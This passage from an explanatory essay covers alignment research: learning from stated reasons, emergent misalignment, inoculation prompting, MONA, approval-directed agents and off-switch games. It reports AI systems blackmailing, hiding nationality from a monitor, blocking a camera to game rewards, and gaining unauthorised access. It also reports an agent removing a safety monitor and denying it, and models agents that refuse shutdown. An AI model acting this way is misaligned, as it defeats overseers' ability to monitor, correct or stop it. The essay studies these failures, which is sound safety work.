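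These gains survived later training. The researchers trained four versions of a small model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the three that had first learned from the constitutional documents kept their advantage to the end. More varied exercises also helped. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises made the honeypot scores improve faster, even though the tools were no use for the task.

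The documents probably affect the model differently from the advice. The advice gives the model examples to explain, which affects the likelihood in the formula above. Documents and stories change the prior by making a well-behaved AI a more ordinary kind of character. That may be very useful, but it isn't quite the same as learning the reason for a verdict.

### What the comparison isolates

The drop from 15% to 3% is the most direct evidence on whether reasons help. Both sets of transcripts showed refusals of similar bait. The number of examples doesn't explain the drop, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set.

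But the reasons weren't the only difference, because the extra instruction could change anything in a response, including its tone and what the model did instead of misbehaving. In the boat example the AI refuses and carries on, while in the other it refuses and raises an objection. The rewriting step is even harder to interpret, because Claude worked from the whole constitution section and could change the advice as well as the argument for it. Kutasov and colleagues describe this step as improving quality. None of their comparisons removes only the reasons while keeping the actions fixed.

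Google DeepMind's experiments suggest another explanation for the weak result from filtering. The researchers studied why the company's model Gemini 3 Flash sometimes blackmails people in a similar test. They trained the base version of the model on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an openly published model, and varied only which model wrote the answers. The blackmail persisted when another Gemini model wrote them, but not when the researchers used the original answers from Olmo's training data.

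They then looked at the 540 prompts on which either model's answer involved playing a role. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the blackmail, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect, so something in the remaining answers was enough to pass it on. Google DeepMind doesn't yet know what. Possible explanations include mild versions of the behaviour that a filter misses, and the model inferring a whole character from the remaining answers.

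A student model can even pick up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. Research published by Anthropic on this effect, called subliminal learning, found that neither language models nor people reading the data could detect the trait, and that it passed only between models built on the same base. Subliminal learning can't explain what happened with Gemini, because the two models had different bases, but it could happen when Claude Sonnet 4 learns from its own transcripts.

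So the 10,000 refusals may have done little because the model that wrote them was inclined to misbehave when tempted, and that inclination showed even in the examples where it refused. On this reading, the extra instruction helped by temporarily giving that model a better character. The reasons in the text would be an effect of that character, and the student might have improved nearly as much if they had been deleted.

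An experiment with the assistant could separate the two explanations. A designer would make four copies of one set of short, sourced replies. Each reply in the first copy would end with "this matters because customers can check it", and each reply in the second with "this matters because it's quick to read". The third copy would add an irrelevant remark of the same length to each reply, and the fourth would add nothing. The designer would train a separate model on each copy, then ask each model to judge long replies with sources and short replies without them. If stated reasons matter, the first two models should disagree about these replies, even though their training data differed only in the reason given. If only the writer's character matters, they should agree.

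### The same act for a different purpose

Experiments on bad behaviour come closer to this design. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including some answers that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

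In a control experiment, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the request so that the user explained they needed insecure code for a harmless purpose, such as a computer security class. A model trained on these examples learned to write the same code but showed almost none of the wider hostility.

The persona account makes sense of this. Say the model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant slips a flaw into the code half the time, and a helpful one does so by accident one time in a thousand. A single flawed answer then raises the probability of malice to

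$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 83\%.$$

If the user has asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would provide it, say, 95% of the time. Because the likelihoods are equal, seeing an assistant provide the flaw leaves the probability of malice at 1%, just as the thousand uninformative verdicts left the probabilities of the four rules unchanged.

Researchers have turned the effect into a technique called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the trait they don't want the model to keep, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still in capitals, because training had linked the Spanish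 to the instruction.

The assistant's designer could use the same method on the original twenty drafts. If every short, sourced reply came with the note "keep this one short", the note would explain the length, and the model should learn mainly about the sources. This would separate length from sourcing without any new drafts. But the designer has to know already that length isn't the reason for the verdicts, so that information comes from the designer and not from the verdicts.

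The technique has also worked in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved much more widely. Changing a line of its instructions during training to make cheating acceptable reduced the wider misconduct by 75–90%, although the model still cheated almost all the time.

In the Spanish example, the researchers think the instruction works by making the training answers less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model in general. They tested this with an instruction that made sense only to a model that knew a certain invented fact, and it worked only after they had taught the model that fact. This result fits the idea that feedback selects among things the model can already represent. The protection isn't complete, because other instructions can still bring out the wider misbehaviour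 after training.

Kutasov and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in reverse. They put an instruction to "stop at nothing" in front of very well-behaved responses and trained on the two together. Misconduct fell further than it did when they trained without the instruction. Good behaviour is more surprising from a model that has just been told to be ruthless, so the model should learn more from each example.

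These experiments are the best evidence that a stated purpose changes what a model learns from the same behaviour. They provide less evidence about how finely a model can distinguish purposes, because a malicious programmer and a security teacher are very different characters. An overseer might want sources so that customers can check them, or because company policy requires them. Both reasons are ordinary, and a model could learn from either without changing its idea of the assistant's character.

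### How far the training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues don't think they have solved the problem. Their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in exercises that reward cheating, and they say good reinforcement learning is still necessary. Their tests cover particular scenarios, so Opus 4.5's 0% score on the honeypots doesn't guarantee the same result in others. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about larger ones. They also can't fully explain several of their results. Other companies may get different results with different base models.

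Later events support their caution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents during security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems or took other unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic attributes the incidents to poor operational security, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, which means finding arguments for what one is already inclined to do. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, so the models involved had presumably received some of this training.

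Motivated reasoning complicates teaching reasons through explanations, because a model that has practised giving good ethical arguments may also be better at giving bad ones. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test behind one of the incidents, replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful, so it could represent the reason against attacking, but the rate of attacks didn't fall.

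In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict *Teaching Claude Why*, where training on refusals also generalised poorly and training on advice was an exception. But Lindsey was writing seven months later, with evidence from newer models. It seems that reasons in the training data help, but that nobody yet knows how to make them help reliably.

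OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions run out. The company has been exploring new training methods to help models learn the five values and follow the Spec's principles. It has promised to share results in future updates, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the document. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week earlier OpenAI had reported that one of its agents removed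 a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

The new Spec also warns against two ways of misusing what a model knows about people. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where its abilities are most needed, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. An assistant that has worked out why the overseer likes sources could make the second mistake by leaving out sources whenever it thinks the customer won't check.

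Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have "overdetermined answers", because several principles support the same one. A model learns little from such an example about which principle matters, just as the assistant learns little from another short, sourced draft. The useful examples are those where principles conflict. To teach the assistant why sources matter, a designer could include a reply whose link satisfies company policy but won't open for the customer, and explain why the overseer rejected it.

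## Acting before the reason is known

A customer asks a question that no short reply can answer, and the assistant has a good source. It must decide whether to send a long, sourced reply while each of its four rules still has a probability of 25%. The overseer would approve the reply under *sourced* and *either* and reject it under *short* and *both*, so the chance of approval is 50%.

The assistant has four ways to decide:

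- Act only where all the candidate rules agree. It then sends nothing, because two of them predict rejection.
- Maximise expected approval. It sends the reply if the likely gain outweighs the likely loss.
- Ask whether a source makes up for length, then make its own decision.
- Defer, by showing the overseer the draft and sending it only if they approve.

Suppose a good reply is worth 1, no reply is worth 0, and using the overseer's time reduces the value by 0.2. If the overseer never makes a mistake, asking and deferring have the same result. The reply goes out half the time, so the average value is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

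| Cost of a bad reply | Send it at once | Send only if all rules agree | Ask or defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.3 |

Asking is better than sending the reply at once when a bad reply costs more than 0.4, which is twice the cost of asking.

If the assistant waits until all the rules on its list agree, it sends only drafts whose verdicts it can already predict, so it never learns which rule is right. A single far-fetched rule can also stop it from sending a draft. For example, if it adds "approve only what arrives before noon" to its list, it will send nothing in the afternoon.

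### Exploring when the rules disagree

Xu and colleagues, who compared how quickly an agent can learn from different kinds of feedback, also propose an algorithm that avoids getting stuck like this. HELiX, short for "Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration", repeats three steps:

1. Keep every hypothesis that fits the feedback so far about as well as the best one does.
2. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, take it.
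3. Otherwise, find the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis promises for any action, and take that action.

The test for agreement in step 2 is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\eta}\,[\,r_\eta(\pi_\eta) - r_\eta(\pi)\,] = 0$$

where $r_\eta(\pi)$ is the reward of policy $\pi$ if hypothesis η is true, and $\pi_\eta$ is the best policy under η. The test succeeds when some policy has no regret under any of them.

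Suppose the assistant must choose between a long reply with a source and a short one without. Neither is best under all four rules, so it tries one, say the long reply. If the overseer approves it, the rule must be *sourced* or *either*, and the long reply is best under each. If the overseer rejects it, the rule must be *short* or *both*. The short reply is best under *short*, and it does no worse than the long reply under *both*, because the overseer would reject each of them. After one verdict, the assistant knows which reply to send, even though two rules are still possible.

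If a short, sourced reply is also possible, HELiX sends it from the start and never investigates the rules. Xu and colleagues intended this, since exploring is a waste once the agent knows the best action.

Step 3 considers only the best case. That suits a game where a bad guess loses one turn, but HELiX would send the long reply even if a bad one lost 3.

Under the same three assumptions as the comparison of feedback, including that the true hypothesis is on the list, the algorithm's total regret over $T$ attempts is guaranteed to grow roughly no faster than $T^{3/4}$. The upper bound on average regret per attempt therefore shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes about 16 times as many attempts.

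A language model can't list every hypothesis, so the practical version of HELiX samples several, proposes an action for each, and scores every action under every hypothesis. Xu and colleagues tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, on text versions of Battleship and Minesweeper. In both games, HELiX collected more reward than the same model did when it formed one hypothesis and acted on it. It also beat a version without the agreement step. Its advantage over the single-hypothesis agent was large in Minesweeper, where gathering information matters most.

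These results depend on the model to propose varied hypotheses that fit the record and to score actions fairly, and Xu and colleagues aren't sure current models can do this reliably. If every sampled hypothesis leaves out tone, a reply can score best under all of them and still seem cold to the overseer.

### Doing what the overseer would approve of

The agent may not need to know the overseer's reason. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an approval-directed agent, which estimates how highly the overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

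The best argument for this is that overseers would disapprove of most of what people fear from a machine with the wrong goal. The assistant doesn't need a theory of honesty to predict a low rating for inventing a source. Nobody has to foresee every situation and write a rule for it, because the overseer can judge new situations too. Mistakes should also do less harm. An overseer who rates carelessly gets a careless assistant, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may resist anyone who tries to change it. An agent that can't tell what the overseer wants can usually ask, since the overseer would probably approve of that.

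The ratings have to reflect what is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. If the overseer would give a detour 0.999 even when the bridge is sound, the agent takes the detour.

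But to predict a rating in a new case, the agent needs some of the knowledge it was supposed to do without. The assistant's prediction for the long, sourced reply is 50%, and it can't improve on that without narrowing down the rules. An approval-directed agent may not need to know which properties matter or how the overseer weighs them, but it does need to predict the verdicts that follow from them, including ones nobody has given yet. Asking helps only if the agent realises it is unsure. An assistant that has wrongly settled on *short* will confidently predict a rejection without asking.

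*Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (2026) defends Christiano's idea but rejects the training methods he developed for it. It builds on a comparison by the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that wants high ratings in the future has a motive to deceive or brainwash the overseer, while an agent that judges its plans by the overseer's present standards lacks that motive, because the overseer would now hate such a plan. The essay describes a similar attitude in people who admire a friend for valuing honesty. They would love that friend's approval but wouldn't want to win it by a trick.

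The essay also describes two unsolved problems. The first is that no human could rate the millions of plans an agent considers, so the agent needs a learned stand-in for the overseer, whose ratings may differ from the overseer's own. A commenter adds that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it. The second is that an overseer can't judge a plan they don't understand, such as one that relies on physics nobody has worked out yet.

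If the overseer approves only what they understand, their understanding limits how well the agent can do. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* points out that if they instead approve whatever looks good, the agent could easily choose a bad plan, because many plans may look good and some of them will be bad.

*In defense of maximization* suggests that the overseer could moderate an argument between two agents with rival proposals, or have slightly weaker AI systems look for problems first. The agent's internal steps could also be approval-directed, so that the agent wouldn't search for plans that exploit the overseer's mistakes. These remedies would probably catch many bad plans, but they help less when neither the overseer nor the helpers can see what is wrong.

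### Approval without waiting for results

An overseer might also approve actions they don't understand because similar ones have turned out well. Experiments at Google DeepMind show why this is risky. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method called "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that come later. MONA trains the agent to choose each action for its own score:

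$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\,\big[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing the action's results. TAMER also chose the action with the highest predicted feedback, but MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps together earn a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want.

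If the assistant writes both its replies and the survey question that customers answer afterwards, ordinary training might teach it to ask "Did you get a reply?", because nearly everyone says yes. MONA would reward it for the question based only on how useful the overseer thinks the question is, not on the good scores that follow.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, using the same feedback for both.

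| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Writes correct but trivial tests, then code that passes them without solving the problem | Earns less measured reward but does better on hidden tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hides the nationality in the wording | Scores about as well as possible without using nationality |
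| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | Pushes in one box |

In the loan data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time, so the agent had a strong incentive to cheat by relying on nationality. It described an English applicant's finances more sceptically than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's. The monitor looked for mentions of nationality and didn't catch this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's didn't.

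The benefit depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. Predict whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task.
2. Predict whether it would help if the agent finished the task.
3. Leave the prediction to someone better at it, such as a prediction market.
4. Finish the task in a simulator and use the result.
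5. Have the agent finish it in a simulator and use the result.
6. Have the agent finish it for real and use the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

Even the third has a loophole. Traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was good. To test approval based on results, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decisions and used its scores as approval. The agent soon learned to hide the nationality again, this time in the summary's tone.

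Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer that supplied approval in the camera task with simple models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. In the original researchers' data, the MONA agent with the perfect overseer also never cheated, and it did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time.

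This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so an assistant could still learn to flatter a customer in one reply. It can miss good strategies that would surprise the overseer. In a famous match of the board game Go, experts thought one of the program AlphaGo's moves was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was still limited.

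### What a shutdown order reveals

An agent already at work also has to decide how to respond when someone rejects its plan or tries to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem with a robot that has three options. It can act at once, which is worth some unknown amount $U$ to a human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

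If the human allows the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0, the robot's gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For the long, sourced reply, let $U$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability. Waiting is then worth 0.5 and acting at once is worth 0. Even if the assistant were 99% sure the reply was good, waiting would be worth 0.99 and acting at once 0.98.

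The robot gains because the human's choice is evidence about $U$. If the human switches it off, the action must have been bad, so a robot trying to do what is best for the human has no reason to resist. A lightning strike that cut the power would not be evidence about $U$. A bare order to stop is harder for the assistant to interpret than a rejected draft, because the overseer could be objecting to any draft in the queue.

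But if the robot is certain what $U$ is, waiting is best only if the human never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch within the child's reach would be a bad idea.

An agent that is sure of the wrong reason will treat its overseer like that toddler. Suppose the overseer uses *sourced*, but the assistant is certain of *short* and knows the overseer slips 5% of the time. For a short, unsourced reply, the assistant expects a value of 1 from sending it at once and 0.95 from waiting for approval. If the overseer rejects the reply, the assistant attributes the rejection to a slip, and even a thousand more rejections won't change its belief.

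A small initial doubt lets the assistant change its mind after a few rejections. Suppose it starts with 99.9% confidence in *short* and 0.1% in *sourced*, and each rejection of a short, unsourced reply is 19 times as likely under *sourced* as under *short*. Its confidence in *short* falls to 98% after one rejection, 73% after two and 13% after three.

For a human who makes mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out the gain from waiting when the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

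$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[p'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{override})$$

Here $p(U)$ is the chance that the human allows the action, $p'(U)$ is how fast that chance rises with $U$, and an override is a decision against the robot's best guess. The robot gains more from waiting when it is more uncertain and when the human's choices follow $U$ more closely. But designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible, because a robot that doubts everything can't choose a useful action to propose.

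### Why an agent might still refuse to defer

Being uncertain helps only if the agent is uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot can take a sure 1 or an option worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns −50 into +54. That robot thinks the option is worth either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes the option even if the human orders it to shut down. It loses 50 in 5% of games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game, while the most anyone can win is 2.

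Carey shows that the human can do well again, averaging 0.9, if the robot must obey shutdown orders whatever it believes. But the problem returns if the robot can find a way around the switch.

Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raise a similar problem, which they call fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned everything it can from people, a shutdown order gives it no new information and so no reason to obey. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that an agent that has learned people's preferences correctly doesn't need to defer, so the real difficulty is making sure it learns them correctly. That seems true, but the critics wanted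 an off switch in case the agent learns them incorrectly.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a small chance of misunderstanding can be enough to stop an agent deferring. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, all equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and letting Alice decide is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, letting her decide is worth

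$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 - 0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5 = 40.5 - 41\,\varepsilon$$

so Rob books without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. This is also where asking and deferring differ. With ε at 2%, Rob would lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer, but he would book the hotel even if she said no.

Rob can reasonably decline to defer if his beliefs about Alice are sensible. But as Neth points out, the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to get those beliefs right.

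An agent may also have good reason not to defer when it knows things the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI with some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

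| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. They do better if the AI runs the version 1.0 code without asking and waits only with the riskier code, for an average of 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

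Other researchers don't want obedience to depend on what the agent infers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate objectives in a strict order, with safety, including respect for the off switch, ahead of the task. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent with no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. Such an agent wouldn't need to be uncertain about its objective. With either design, the assistant could stop sending drafts when told to, before working out which of its rules the order is evidence against.
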